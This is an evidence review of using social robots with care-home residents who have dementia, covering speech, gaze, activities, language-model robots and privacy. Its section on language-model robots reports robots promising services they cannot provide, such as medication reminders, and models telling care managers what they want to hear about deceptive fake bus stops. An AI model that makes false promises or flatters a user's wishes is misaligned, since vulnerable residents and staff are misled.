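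Lights can help people predict where a robot is going. Hebesberger and colleagues suggest flashing lights or a head that turns in the direction of travel. A turning head may be easier for someone with dementia to understand, because they don't have to learn what a light means.

If staff turn off autonomous roaming and bring the robot to residents themselves, it can't surprise anyone by driving up alone. But this takes staff time, and a resident who can't walk may see the robot less often. Haba and colleagues chose Lovot partly because it could approach busy care workers, who would have to interrupt their work to pick up a robot like PARO. A home can instead limit roaming to one room with good sight lines, and keep the robot out of bedrooms unless the resident agrees. The charging station needs to be away from evacuation routes and narrow passages.

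**Hours.** In Noto, Lovot ran from 8 a.m. to midnight so that night staff could use it too. Those hours would be a poor choice near bedrooms, where a noise or a moving shape in the dark could frighten someone half asleep. Stopping the robot earlier avoids this, but leaves residents who are restless or lonely in the evening without it.

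## Planning its speech, gaze and activities

A robot that moves slowly and keeps its distance can still upset a resident by what it says, how it looks at her or what it asks her to do. Staff or suppliers can change much of this before the first session, though they have less evidence to guide them than on speed and distance.

### Speech that residents can follow

In *From idle to interaction*, Manavi, Carros and colleagues describe games and exercises they developed for Pepper with a large nursing home in Siegen, Germany. At first, many residents could not understand the robot because it spoke too fast, its voice was too high, or they were not used to artificial speech. The researchers changed the voice before starting a ten-week evaluation with ten residents who had mild cognitive impairment (problems with memory or thinking that are less severe than dementia).

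Older people usually lose hearing most at high pitches and need more time to process speech. *How can robots facilitate physical, cognitive, and social engagement* (2024), a study in an American nursing home for military veterans, recommends a lower voice, slower speech, longer pauses and a signal before the robot starts talking, so that residents don't miss the first words. Residents often could not tell where a robot's voice was coming from. One understood every word from a small robot called Misty but did not realise Misty was speaking. A voice with no obvious source could alarm someone who has hallucinations, so it helps if the robot has a mouth or light that moves with its speech.

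The robot may also fail to understand the resident. *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2025) reports that a talking robot's speech recognition frequently failed in tests with five people with dementia in independent living facilities. In Siegen, Pepper listened for a stored answer in its proverb game. A resident who gives the right answer too quietly, or in slightly different words, may get no response and think she was wrong.

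Pepper also kept waiting when a resident had not heard its question, and carried on with its program when someone began to tell a story. Other robots repeat the question until they detect an answer. By the third time, a resident may feel that she is failing a test, so it is safer for the robot to repeat the question once and then move on.

### Questions, commands and praise

A quiz can expose a resident's memory loss to everyone in the room. In Siegen, four or five residents sat in a semicircle around Pepper, and people in the corridor could see in through the windows. The proverb game softened this a little, because Pepper said that it had forgotten how its proverbs ended and asked the residents for help. But a resident who couldn't finish a proverb would still fail in front of her neighbours. Manavi and colleagues do not report that anyone felt humiliated, and caregivers said that another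 quiz got residents talking about their past.

Akinrintoyo and Salomons built their robot around principles from cognitive stimulation therapy, which uses conversation and themed activities to help people with mild to moderate dementia. Two of the principles are to connect with people rather than correct them, and to ask for opinions rather than facts. Their prototype did not fully follow the second, because it showed people a picture of a famous place, such as Buckingham Palace, and asked whether they could identify it.

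The wordings below apply the same principles. They are illustrations, not tested scripts.

| What the robot might say | A safer version | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "What is this building called?" | "Would you like to live here?" | There is no wrong answer |
| "No, try again." | "I have 'in a day'. Shall we do another?" | It gives the answer without marking hers |
| "Lift your left arm." | "I'm lifting an arm. Join in if you like." | She can choose to watch |
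| "Clever girl!" | "Thank you, that was a good answer." | It sounds like one adult talking to another |

Some people with dementia find an instruction easier to follow than a choice, so a command is not always ruder than a question. One professional interviewed for *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) said a robot should know whether a person "likes being told or asked". Residents may also enjoy giving commands. In the veterans' home, they acted like drill sergeants and told a tiny robot called Cozmo to salute.

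Praise can also please people. One woman in Siegen giggled when Pepper praised her, and kissed it several times after it congratulated her on correct answers. The evidence that a childish tone insults residents comes mostly from their comments about toys and toy-like robots, not from comparisons of different kinds of praise. Staff can listen to the recorded phrases beforehand and consider whether they would speak that way to a colleague.

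### Breathing and singing with a partner

In *Exploring robot-led activities between people living with dementia and family care partners*, Limprayoon, Ghose and colleagues (2026) asked participants directly about discomfort. Seventeen people with dementia each did a breathing exercise and sang with a robot, alongside a spouse, partner, parent or child. The robot, Ommie, wears a knitted sweater, and its body expands and contracts so that people can feel the breathing rhythm with their hands. It led them through six breaths, allowing four seconds each to breathe in, hold, breathe out and hold again. For the singing, pairs chose from five well-known songs and read the lyrics on a tablet.

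The study took place at a residential dementia-care facility, in a room furnished like a living room. The participants lived in its assisted-living areas or came in for classes and social activities. The researchers left out residents of the skilled-nursing areas because of the risks, so the group was probably more able than most care-home residents. On average, they could do five of six basic tasks, such as dressing and eating, without help.

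One of the 17 people with dementia reported discomfort during the breathing exercise, and two did during the singing. With so few people, the exact 95% confidence intervals for the true rates are wide, from about 0.1% to 29% for the breathing exercise and about 1.5% to 36% for the singing.

The discomfort came more from confusion or worry about performing well than from fear of the robot. Some people were unsure what to do next. One pair found the lyrics too fast, and another participant struggled to keep up with a high-pitched song. These problems are easier to fix than fear, because staff can slow the lyrics, lower the key or shorten the breath-holds.

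Limprayoon and colleagues asked about discomfort immediately after each activity, which helps people who would soon forget how they felt. But some participants had trouble understanding the questions, and three of the pairs had helped design the robot. People may also have been reluctant to complain in front of a relative who was enjoying the session.

The relatives probably prevented some distress. In five pairs, people laughed and joked about mistakes such as singing too early or off-key. When one woman's partner withdrew during an unfamiliar song, she went back to the first song and her partner joined in again. The robot could not have made that decision because it was following a script. A resident who sings with a robot and four people she barely knows has less protection from embarrassment.

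### Exercise and rude jokes

Performance anxiety also appeared in the group exercises in Siegen. As the groups grew, residents who had taken part earlier became less active. When the researchers asked whether the robot's instructions were unclear, one woman replied, "That's gymnastics. He can do it beautifully." The researchers thought residents lacked the confidence to copy the robot in front of a large group. One researcher started copying Pepper, and the residents slowly joined in.

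Residents mostly copied Pepper's movements and ignored its spoken instructions. They rarely did the leg exercises it described, because the robot has no legs to demonstrate them. By the end, some no longer needed a demonstration, and most moved more confidently.

Participants attended between two and 14 of the 17 sessions. The researchers had excluded people who could not move without assistance, so the results provide little evidence about the frailest residents.

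The veterans' home tried six robots in nine one-hour sessions, with two to 11 people at each. In one game, residents and NAO took turns copying each other's poses. Outgoing residents tended to lead and quieter ones to follow. Residents could move quickly when leading, but they could follow the robot only if it moved slowly and repeated its poses. The camera had trouble tracking people who could not sit upright or who kept their arms close to their sides. If the robot does not respond to a resident's movements, she may think she is doing them badly.

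Experts interviewed for the same study said that even the word "exercise" can make people fear being judged. They suggested starting with a few minutes led by the robot and letting people watch before joining in. A robot should therefore not keep urging residents to take part while they are watching.

The most unusual activity was a poker game with PokerBot, a googly-eyed robot head that insulted the players and told crude jokes. The players laughed, but after one particularly lewd remark, staff who were watching worried that the robot might seem disrespectful. The residents did not appear to share this worry, and later said they were interested in the robot.

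This is weak evidence for using crude humour elsewhere, because most participants were male veterans and a researcher was operating PokerBot remotely. A joke can also target someone who can't answer back. One resident made Misty say something acerbic, then told a friend who could not speak that this was how he would sound. The two may well have shared the joke, but staff who know them could judge that better than an outsider. Staff shouldn't ban rude jokes for everyone just because they find them undignified, and they shouldn't play them to a resident who has not chosen to hear them.

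### When eye contact feels like staring

To follow a face, a robot finds it in a camera image and turns its head or eyes to bring the face to the centre, repeating this many times a second. Eye contact can help residents in a group see whom the robot is addressing. One resident in Siegen, whom Manavi and colleagues call P1, waved in almost every session when Pepper looked at her. Another resident was less pleased and said, "now he's looking at you intensely, isn't he?"

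People usually look away from time to time during a conversation, but a face-tracking robot may not. Flat eyes on a screen may also seem to look at everyone in the room at once, like the eyes in some portraits. The makers of Navel, a German robot, used curved lenses to avoid this, according to Worldcrunch.

Face tracking can also startle people when the robot loses the face it was following. While P1 sat in her wheelchair in front of Pepper, the robot suddenly looked up, apparently searching for someone standing. She cried out in surprise, then laughed.

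The laboratory evidence is fairly reassuring, but it comes from healthier people. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults*, Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues (2026) had 35 adults aged 70 or over, none with dementia, talk to both the robot Navel and a person. Navel tracked their faces and made eye contact. Overall stress did not differ significantly between the two conversations, and heart rates were slightly lower with the robot. This does not show that the eye contact was harmless, because Navel made eye contact with every participant. An experimenter in another room chose Navel's replies, which spared participants many of the misunderstandings that a robot working alone would have caused.

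OFFIS (2025), a computer science institute, had the humanoid robot Ameca read stories, with and without facial expressions and gestures, to 23 older people in a German care home. Their first reactions were mostly positive, though many called the experience "unusual". Neither this comparison nor the Siegen study isolates the effect of gaze, and it is unclear whether any care-home study has.

Until someone tests the effect of gaze separately, staff can take precautions such as placing the robot at a slight angle, setting it to look away regularly if the software allows, and turning off face tracking for a resident who dislikes it. If a resident turns her head away, nobody should move the robot back into her view.

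### A conversation with a silent robot

Before one session in Siegen, P1 spent 13 minutes talking to Pepper while staff fetched the other residents. Pepper was in standby mode and could not answer. But it turned towards her voice, blinked its lights and seemed to nod at the right moments, and this was enough to keep her talking.

She asked whether Pepper remembered her from the day before. When it did not reply, she said she would be sad and have to cry. She asked whether it was sad, tired or thirsty, and wondered whether she was talking too much. Later she told it that her husband had died from smoking and was buried nearby. She stopped when the other residents came in.

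P1 called Pepper a friend and liked to arrive early to be alone with it, so she may have enjoyed the conversation. Still, she was looking for reasons why a friend would not answer, and she considered whether her own behaviour was one. Staff can easily prevent this by switching the robot off fully or turning it away until someone is ready to run the session. They should also explain its silence, even if they have done so before. Manavi and colleagues warn that caregivers may gradually stop explaining because such misunderstandings happen so often.

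### Robots that use language models

Newer robots can compose replies using a large language model, software trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. This makes conversation more flexible than a script. *Acceptability and usability of a socially assistive robot* (2025) reports that usability and acceptability rose at a geriatric hospital in Paris after several upgrades to the robot, most notably the addition of a language model. The participants were patients and their informal carers, not care-home residents.

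*Social Robotics in Long-Term Care* (2026), published by the robotics industry federation IFR, describes a pilot of the robot Navel in two German care homes. Staff started and accompanied the sessions, which usually lasted 10 to 30 minutes. Many residents were curious, and staff reported enjoyment and encouragement. Staff wanted faster replies and more reliable speech recognition, and the robot did not save them time. The care provider's own institute evaluated the pilot, and the report does not give the number of residents or the number of bad reactions.

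**False statements.** A language model can generate convincing promises that the robot cannot keep. Worldcrunch reports that Navel has offered to schedule a hair appointment that it could not book, and has said that it loves riding motorcycles. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide (2024) found a more dangerous case in commercial care software, where a robot repeatedly offered to remind people to take their medication although it had no such function. A resident could spend an afternoon waiting for a hairdresser, or miss a dose. Before residents meet the robot, staff should ask it for help with appointments, medicines, telephone calls and emergencies to see what it promises.

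**Unwanted intimacy.** Some caregivers told Navel's makers that residents "open up more" to the robot than to them. Personal questions may encourage this. In *Factors Influencing Conversational Engagement in Robot-Delivered Individual Cognitive Stimulation Therapy*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) studied eight people with dementia who used a robot at home for a week. Participants gave longer answers and talked more about themselves when the robot personalised its questions. The researchers treat this as better engagement, but a resident may later regret what she said, especially if she did not realise the robot might store it.

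A robot can also fail to detect that someone wants to end a conversation. At a German facility for people with disabilities, which is not a care home for older people, Navel kept asking a man named Klaus about his jigsaw puzzle when he wanted his supervisor's attention. The supervisor eventually switched the robot off. When Worldcrunch published its report, Navel could not be interrupted while speaking, so saying "stop" might not have worked. A home should check whether its robot stops when asked.

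**Dead relatives and going home.** A resident may ask the robot where her husband is, years after he died, or say that she must go home to her children. If the robot says that her husband has died, she may grieve as if hearing it for the first time, and if it says that he is coming at four, she may wait for him. There seems to be no published case of a language-model robot causing distress in this situation in a care home.

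Language models also tend to agree with the person using them. Kolb (2026), in *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, asked four models about fake bus stops, where residents who want to leave a care home can wait for a bus that never comes. The models answered less carefully when the question was presented as coming from a ward manager who already wanted such a stop. One model's average score fell from 6.0 to 0.2 out of 7 on a checklist of ethical points, such as whether the answer mentioned deception. Kolb tested advice to staff, so the results only hint at how a robot might answer a resident who insists that her bus is due. One of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also scored all the answers, including its own.

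Developers can give the model information about the resident. The system in *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) adds a profile of the person, including their emotional triggers, to each prompt. This could help a robot avoid asking a resident about her dead husband, if someone has recorded his death. Even then, the model may not follow the prompt.

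*Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* reports that human carers often choose not to correct someone who is disoriented, because a correction can itself cause distress. When a resident asks for a dead relative, a robot could similarly respond to the feeling ("You're thinking about him today") and then call a member of staff. It should offer to fetch someone only if it can. Until a home has tested these conversations, a resident who often asks for dead relatives should not talk to the robot alone.

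### The dispute over simulated feeling

Navel tilts its head, makes eye contact and adjusts its behaviour to the emotions its software estimates from a person's face. A carer might reasonably call this manipulation, because it invites the resident to respond as she would to someone who cares about her. Manavi and colleagues similarly write that if a robot meets someone's social needs by creating an apparent bond, people may see this as deception by the robot or by whoever introduced it. Leineweber and colleagues quote an argument that a robot companion could make a lonely person even more aware that nobody cares about them.

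The main reply is that residents often know what the robot is and do not mind. In Siegen, some called Pepper a "little man" or "little animal", but they mostly called it a robot, and the researchers believe nobody mistook it for a person or an animal. In the Navel pilot, residents generally saw the robot as an object, though one said they had "grown attached to him". Simulated patience can also be welcome. A professional interviewed by Akinrintoyo and Salomons for their earlier study pointed out that a robot would not roll its eyes when someone with dementia repeated herself.

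This reply is most convincing for people with mild impairment. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025), a review of research on deception, covers 26 studies of 558 people with dementia. Among participants whose severity was reported, only 22 (13%) had severe dementia. Even P1, whose impairment was mild, asked a silent robot whether it was sad. She may have been playing, but her concern could also have been real.

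A home can set limits on what a robot says without settling this dispute. The robot can acknowledge a resident's feelings by saying "That sounds hard." If it says "I was lonely without you," it claims to have feelings of its own and may make her feel guilty for leaving it, much as some residents worry that a robot cat is hungry. Staff can test for this by asking the robot whether it missed them. If it says yes, they can ask the supplier to change the answer before any resident hears it.

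## Checking what the robot records and whether residents feel watched

A robot that follows a resident's face or greets her by name has to collect information about her. She may lose privacy without noticing, or she may feel watched by a robot that records nothing. Staff need to check for both problems because the remedies differ. Changing a setting may stop the robot from recording, but it won't reassure someone who dislikes the robot's eyes.

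### What three kinds of robot sense, send and store

Staff can trace a robot's data by checking what its sensors pick up, what it computes on board, what it sends out of the building, what it or anyone else stores, and who can see the result.

A robot pet with touch sensors usually collects the least data. When a resident strokes PARO, a robot seal, its sensors turn the pressure into electrical signals, and a computer inside it selects a movement or a cry. Wong, Hung and colleagues (2024), in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Robots in Long-Term Care Homes*, note that PARO also remembers what users do and repeats actions that got a good response. It must store something about how people have treated it, though perhaps only a tally of which actions worked. A pet that only reacts to touch and movement, like the Joy for All cat, needs no memory of the resident, no camera and no internet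 connection. Lovot is made for hugging, but it has cameras and microphones, which a home should check as carefully as a humanoid robot's.

A humanoid such as Pepper captures images many times a second. Its software looks for a face, may compare it with stored faces, and may estimate the person's mood. Other software turns speech into text and selects a reply. Each of these steps can happen on the robot or on a company's computers elsewhere. For example, a robot that relies on an online language model must send at least the words it picked up. The robot may delete the picture within a second but keep the resident's name, a set of numbers describing her face and a transcript of what she said.

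How much data a talking robot stores depends on the company that built it. For *Balancing personalization and privacy* (2026), Mannheim, Edan and colleagues interviewed 18 developers and researchers, who together named 41 types of data that social robots for older people use. A product manager said that "everything, everything, everything is saved" by his company's robot, including whole conversations, the time of each remark, the user's contacts, and answers about sleep and meals. By contrast, a director at a robot company said that its robots recognised speech and faces on board and could work entirely offline, and that a buyer who connected one to the internet took on responsibility for the data.

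Mannheim and colleagues sort robots by whether they store personal data and whether they connect to the internet. A robot that does neither can't recognise a resident from one session to the next. One that stores data but stays offline can greet her by name, and the main risk is that someone gains access to the robot itself. If a robot connects but stores nothing, what she says may still be sent outside the home. A robot that does both can offer the most personal conversation but also exposes the most personal data.

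A telepresence robot has to send out live pictures and sound, because that is its purpose. Most of its on-board processing helps it drive. *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes* describes sensors that help such robots avoid obstacles, and controls that let relatives adjust the robot's height, view and sound from a distance. The Norwegian robot in *Using a Robot to Address the Well-Being, Social Isolation, and Loneliness* was simpler, an iPad on a stand that ran on a secure health platform. A secure platform can keep strangers out of the call, but it can't control who is sitting beside the relative or stop the relative from recording the screen.

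| Step | Robot pet with touch sensors | Humanoid with cameras | Telepresence robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up | Touch and movement, sometimes sound and light | Faces, voices, touch and the room | Everything in view and earshot during a call |
| Works out on board | Which movement or sound to make | Where a face is, and sometimes whose it is or what mood it shows | How to avoid obstacles |
| Sends out | Usually nothing | Anything from nothing to speech and images | Live video and sound |
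| Stores | Little or nothing | Anything from nothing to profiles and whole conversations | Usually a log of calls, and a recording if someone makes one |
| Who may see it | Usually nobody | Staff, the supplier and outside software companies | The caller and anyone nearby |

These are typical designs, and a software update can change them, so a home should ask the supplier to fill in the same five rows for the exact model and version it is offering. Staff can check some of the answers themselves. If they disconnect the robot from the internet, any features that stop working probably depended on sending data out. Features that keep working may still send data, because a robot can store it and send it later. Staff can also open the relatives' app while a colleague stands by the bed, the armchair and the bathroom door in turn, to see how much of the room appears on the screen.

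Care homes may be unable to switch off one kind of recording and still use the robot's other functions. The product manager told Mannheim and colleagues that his robot had no such setting and that people covered its cameras instead. When he had one at home, he used a plastic cover made by the company. He suggested that anyone who brings a robot with cameras into the house probably cares less about privacy. This argument is weak for private homes, since people may want the robot for other reasons, and weaker for care homes, where someone else usually brings the robot in.

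### Recording without unease, and unease without recording

The robot teddy bears in Osaka could time residents' answers without anyone feeling uneasy. Emilsson, Karlsson and Svensson (2023), however, report in *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes* that cameras in residents' rooms made some staff uncomfortable at three Swedish nursing homes. These staff believed at first that the cameras recorded all the time and filmed them as they worked, and joked that "we must look good in the hair before going to work". They later learned that they had been wrong about the recording.

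Those staff needed only a correct explanation, which they could remember, but a resident with dementia may forget it and still see the lens. She may also see a lens where there is none. Developers told Mannheim and colleagues that even blinking eyes on a screen can make a robot seem to be always watching. A robot cat's glass eyes, or the way Pepper turns to face people, could have the same effect on a suspicious resident.

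Telling people more about a robot doesn't always reassure them. Mannheim and colleagues cite research in which explaining both a robot's speech and face recognition raised more privacy concerns than explaining face recognition alone. This is no reason to tell residents less, because people who learned about both had more to be concerned about. But a home can't treat residents' calm as proof that it explained the robot well.

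### Hiding a surprise party from a camera and a robot

*Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors in a Home* (2012) is the most direct test of whether older people act differently in front of a robot's camera. Caine, Šabanović and Carter expected a robot to make people more aware of being watched than a wall camera would, and a moving robot to have the strongest effect.

Eighteen people aged 69 to 88 took part, all living independently in a retirement community. Each came to a five-room research house at Indiana University and named someone who might one day be their caregiver. The researchers asked them to imagine that this person was monitoring them, and assigned them at random to one of three devices, with six people for each:

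- a camera high on the wall;
- a low robot, about 40 centimetres across, with a webcam on top, which stayed in one place;
- the same robot trailing them around, steered by a research assistant in another room.

The participants then had up to 30 minutes to prepare a surprise birthday party for the caregiver. They phoned a guest, blew up a balloon, hung a banner, received flowers, iced a cupcake and put on a "happy birthday" T-shirt. The party was a harmless secret, so the researchers could study hiding without filming anything embarrassing.

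The researchers looked for privacy-enhancing behaviours, meaning things people do to avoid being seen or heard. People covered the camera with a picture or sticky tape, turned the robot's webcam away, set up the party in another room, walked backwards, or crossed their arms over the T-shirt. Some were careful about what they said on the phone. One participant under the wall camera stood with their back to it while dialling, blew up the balloon behind a chair and left it there until the tape was ready.

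Four of the six people with the wall camera hid something, compared with one of the six with the still robot and one of the six with the moving robot. The researchers had predicted the opposite pattern.

Caine and colleagues combined the two robot groups and called the difference significant, with a p-value of .057. This is above the usual threshold of .05, and it also comes from a one-sided test. Six of the 18 people hid, and there are 18,564 ways to choose six people from 18. In 1,063 of them, at least four of the six belong to the camera group:

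1,063 ÷ 18,564 = 0.057

A one-sided test suits a prediction made in advance, but here the prediction pointed the other way. A two-sided test also counts results at least as unlikely in the opposite direction. There are 924 of these, in which nobody in the camera group hides:

(1,063 + 924) ÷ 18,564 = 0.107

If the device made no difference, a result this lopsided would turn up in about one in nine such experiments. The groups were also very small, so the exact 95% confidence intervals are wide. The interval for the share who would hide from the wall camera runs from 22% to 96%, and the interval for each robot runs from less than 1% to 64%.

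Counting the people who hid also leaves out how often each of them did. Most of them hid between one and five times, but one person in the camera group and the only person who hid from the moving robot each hid 12 times. The person who hid from the robot may have found its presence as noticeable as the researchers expected.

Chance could therefore explain the whole difference. If the difference was real, people may not have thought of the robot as a camera, even though the webcam was in plain sight. Older people have had decades to get used to cameras on walls, but most have never had to think about what a robot can see. The interviews afterwards did not support this explanation. Participants compared the still robot to Skype or to a "remote TV and speaker type system", and one said of the moving robot, "I felt like it was kind of following me around". But they gave these answers when a researcher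 asked them what the device did, so they may have known about the camera and forgotten it while icing a cupcake. One participant with the moving robot said, "I paid no attention to it. As if it wasn't there."

The wall camera also had a better view, because it was mounted near the ceiling and took in much of the room, while the robots sat close to the floor. One person with the moving robot thought it was not in the right place to see anything. People who did not hide from the robots may have reasonably judged that the robots could see less. Others assumed that the caregiver would already be on her way to the party and would not be watching. Everyone Caine and colleagues list as giving this reason was in one of the robot groups. A replication would have to put the robot's camera at the same height as the wall camera and make clear that the caregiver was watching at that moment.

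The participants also rated how comfortable they would feel doing various things at home, with and without the device. With it, they expected to be less comfortable being naked or intimate, and slightly less comfortable even blowing their nose. The largest drop was for sex with a partner. They expected to be slightly more comfortable exercising, dancing and arguing, perhaps because they thought someone would notice if they fell or became ill. Comfort about sex fell by about 5 points on average with the wall camera and the still robot, but by only half a point with the moving robot. Caine and colleagues suggest that people may have thought they could shoo the moving robot out of the room. If so, it will be less reassuring to a resident who can't send it away.

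The experiment suggests that people who don't hide from a robot may still mind being watched. Most participants behaved as usual around the robots, for reasons that included being busy with the task and believing that nobody was looking. These reasons don't show that they were comfortable with being watched. Participants could also walk into the next room, which many care-home residents can't do.

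### What residents say they fear

*Fears about Social Robots in Nursing* (Carros, Jockisch and colleagues, 2023) describes four worries that came up repeatedly in conversations with residents and their carers over seven years of using Pepper and other robots in German nursing homes. One was monitoring. The other three were about losing human care: homes might use robots to save money, rely on them for conversation and rehabilitation, or leave residents lonelier.

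Monitoring worried people mainly because they did not know where the robot's recordings went and feared that someone with bad intentions might get hold of them. Relatives raised the same concern about camera images and sound recordings. This concern is different from disliking the robot's gaze, and a home can answer it with facts if it has traced where the recordings go.

This catalogue can't show how common any of the fears is. It combines several projects, gives no counts, and does not separate what residents said from what their carers said for them. Carros and colleagues say it is not representative. Still, they had spent years in homes where residents used robots, and monitoring was only one of several worries. A home that reassures residents about cameras but not about whether the robot will replace a care worker's visit may leave the larger worry unaddressed.

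Staff worried that residents might accept a robot out of resignation, because they depend on others and feel too weak to say no. If so, a resident who never objects to the camera may not have agreed to it.

### When the person watching is a relative

A telepresence robot can let relatives watch a resident. She may not care what a software company knows about her, but she may mind very much if her son sees her being washed.

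*Living with a robot at home* describes a project that placed 20 Double telepresence robots in five care homes in British Columbia between 2021 and 2024. The robots often stood in residents' own rooms. Relatives could start a call, drive the robot and talk to the resident without help from staff, and the resident did not have to do anything. This means a person with dementia doesn't have to operate a tablet, and a daughter in another city can visit when no care worker is free. But the resident may also have no way to decline a call. A relative may appear while the resident is half dressed or using a commode, and the camera may also show a roommate who has not agreed to be seen.

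Hung (2022), in *Using Telepresence Robots to Support Family Virtual Visits During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, gives preliminary results from four Canadian homes. Residents, relatives and staff accepted the robot as an easy way to connect but had concerns about privacy. It is unclear from the summary which concerns came from residents. *The perceptions of university students on technological and ethical risks* cites earlier research in which care workers and relatives, who were the ones viewing residents, worried about privacy and about how much control residents had over the calls.

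*Facilitators and barriers to using telepresence robots in aged care settings*, a review, found that residents, relatives and care workers still preferred the robots to other means of communication. In the Norwegian study, relatives said that seeing a resident's face during a call helped them judge how she was.

However, the Norwegian calls do not show how an unexpected visit feels to residents, because staff arranged and attended the calls and relatives did not use the function for moving the robot. One of the five residents became agitated after a call and needed staff to follow up. She may have felt watched, or she may have been upset that her family had vanished from the screen. The researchers interviewed relatives and staff but not the residents, so the reason is unknown.

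Scheduled calls avoid many of these problems, and the robot can face the wall between calls. The next section covers how a resident can refuse a visit or keep the robot out of her room.

### Carers and the people they monitor

People tend to like monitoring more when they are the ones who see the results. *Attitudes, Privacy, and Adoption Barriers in the AgeTech Sector* (Wrigley, 2026) reports two American surveys for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit. They covered 1,000 people aged 55 or older and 1,005 people who cared for an older adult. Each person rated two of four imaginary products.

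One of the four products was an artificial companion called Alfie, which would chat, give reminders and answer calls automatically. Carers could also "look in" through a camera on the television without disturbing the older person. Of the carers, 43.9% said they would be comfortable using it, compared with 28.5% of the older people, the widest gap for any of the products. For a pill dispenser that alerted carers to missed doses, the figures were 53.6% and 45.0%.

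Wrigley blames the camera for the resistance to Alfie. That is plausible, but Alfie also talked, managed routines and answered the telephone, and some people may have disliked those features more. The two groups also answered slightly different questions, because carers rated their comfort in using the product as carers. And Alfie was software, not a robot, and was described to people who mostly still lived at home and whose average age was 68. The gap in a care home may be a different size but is probably in the same direction, so a home that asks only relatives and staff whether a camera is acceptable is likely to get too favourable an answer.

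The carers' survey also shows how hard it is to interpret a lack of objections. About three-quarters of carers said that the older person had never wanted to withdraw consent to share data. Wrigley reads this as a likely sign that older people had permanently lost control of their data. It could equally mean that they were content, had forgotten about the sharing or never knew of it. Some might also have changed their minds without the carers hearing about it.

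### Robots that read emotions

Some robots also estimate how a resident feels. The software measures features such as the position of her mouth and eyebrows or the pitch of her voice, compares them with examples that people have labelled, and selects the closest label, such as "sad" or "angry". The robot may then speak to her, play music or alert staff.

For *User requirements for an emotion-intelligent autonomous care robot in long-term care* (2026), Harmsen, Adam and colleagues held 13 focus groups and 20 interviews about a planned robot of this kind. The Dutch participants were care professionals, relatives, people with dementia and people with intellectual disabilities. They saw the appeal of a robot that might notice distress in someone who can't describe it, and respond when no member of staff is free.

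Participants thought the cameras could improve safety, but worried about privacy and wanted the robot to delete data it no longer needed. A relative of someone with an intellectual disability found it intrusive that "someone is captured in their pure emotion on camera", but accepted that it could be useful. Professionals in dementia care feared that the robot would misread people with advanced dementia and make their distress worse. Their concern is reasonable, because a system trained on more expressive faces may mistake these residents' fear for calm.

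Harmsen and colleagues recommend that the robot pass uncertain cases to staff and keep a clear log of what it detected and did. The log would help staff find mistakes, but it would also record the resident's moods, so somebody would have to protect it.

Objections to emotion reading go beyond data security. Löbe and Petersen (2025), in *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, showed 12 people with dementia and 15 family carers in Germany a comic strip about a camera that detects negative emotions and alerts a carer. Many participants objected even though the system in the story did not transmit any pictures or sound. A man with dementia who lived at home said that if a camera tracked him, "I'd rather go somewhere else or something". Processing everything on the device would do little for him, because he objected to the camera following him.

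Several carers also defended the right to be in a bad mood. One imagined someone rushing over to calm a person at the first sign of annoyance, compared it to drugging them, and said aggression is "just part of life, too". Another carer, who found arguments exhausting, was more hopeful and thought an early warning might prevent some of them. Both could be right, since an alert that stops a fight between two residents may also stop one of them from being justifiably angry.

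Nobody in the study had used the camera, which was not part of a robot. The answers show that people with dementia, mostly in its early stages, can form clear views about monitoring, but not how they would feel after living with the camera for a month.

### Staff who feel monitored

A robot that films residents usually also films the staff who care for them. Some care workers told Carros and colleagues that they were afraid managers would use the robot's cameras to check on them. A robot might report that a bath took too long, but not that the resident had broken down in tears and needed to talk. Others worried that software could detect a bad back from the way they walked, or build a psychological profile from their speech. Carros and colleagues do not report that any home had used a robot in these ways.

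Wong and colleagues, who reviewed 33 publications on robots in care homes, cite research in which some care providers said they felt robots were monitoring their work. They also report that staff in a study of the robot Pepper worried about residents' privacy, particularly because it has cameras in its forehead.

*A qualitative exploration of care home workers' views and training needs* reports interviews with 23 workers in four British care homes that had hosted a trial of Pepper. This may be the same Pepper study, although the paper mentions recording in general and not the forehead cameras. One worker thought it would be wrong to have the robot present during dressing or personal care "if it was recording or something". Another described a white figure with big black eyes that could frighten someone with dementia. A third worried about a resident forgetting that the robot was in her room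 and waking in the night to find it beside her.

Yet in the same interviews, workers also suggested more monitoring. They thought a robot could watch for falls, supervise colleagues to reduce mistakes, or stay in a room and provide evidence of what happened. They had seen Pepper only briefly, and none of these functions was in use. Perhaps a worker who is alone with 15 residents can want a robot's help watching them and still resent being watched by it.

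Staff unease can affect residents too. A care worker who thinks a robot is reporting on her may hurry her conversations with residents, or move the robot out of the room when a resident wants it there. She may also be unable to reassure a resident convincingly. Managers should tell staff what the robot records about them, who can see it, and whether anyone may use it to judge their work. If the recordings may be used that way, managers should expect staff to cover the camera.

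### What fixed cameras add to the comparison

The three Swedish homes offer the best evidence that monitoring can make residents more comfortable, though their cameras were fixed in the rooms and were not part of robots. About 50 people lived in the homes, most of them with cognitive impairment, and 44 had a camera. Emilsson and colleagues interviewed 16 staff roughly six months after the cameras were installed.

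Before the cameras were installed, night staff usually woke residents at least three times a night by opening the door to check on them. Some residents disliked these visits and felt that staff were following or watching them. With the cameras, staff could look at a screen when a bed alarm went off and see whether someone was getting up or had only dropped a blanket. Staff said that residents slept better, were less anxious the next day and needed fewer sedatives. A camera can therefore be less intrusive than repeated night visits from staff.

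The homes also limited what the cameras could do. The cameras faced the bed and did not show the toilet. Staff switched them on for the night and could watch for only a few minutes at a time, after which the system allowed another 30 seconds. A log recorded who had looked and when. Few of these limits carry over automatically to a robot. Its view changes whenever it moves or turns its head, so a resident can't learn which part of the room it doesn't cover. A robot used for conversation is also most active when the resident is awake and most likely to notice it.

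Some people disliked even these cameras. One staff member knew of someone who had hung a cap over theirs because they felt monitored. Another said that a very suspicious resident could not have had a camera, because it might have become "something very negative". Staff also could not see everything on the screen, and sometimes found the next morning that a resident had vomited or soiled the bed, which a visit would have revealed.

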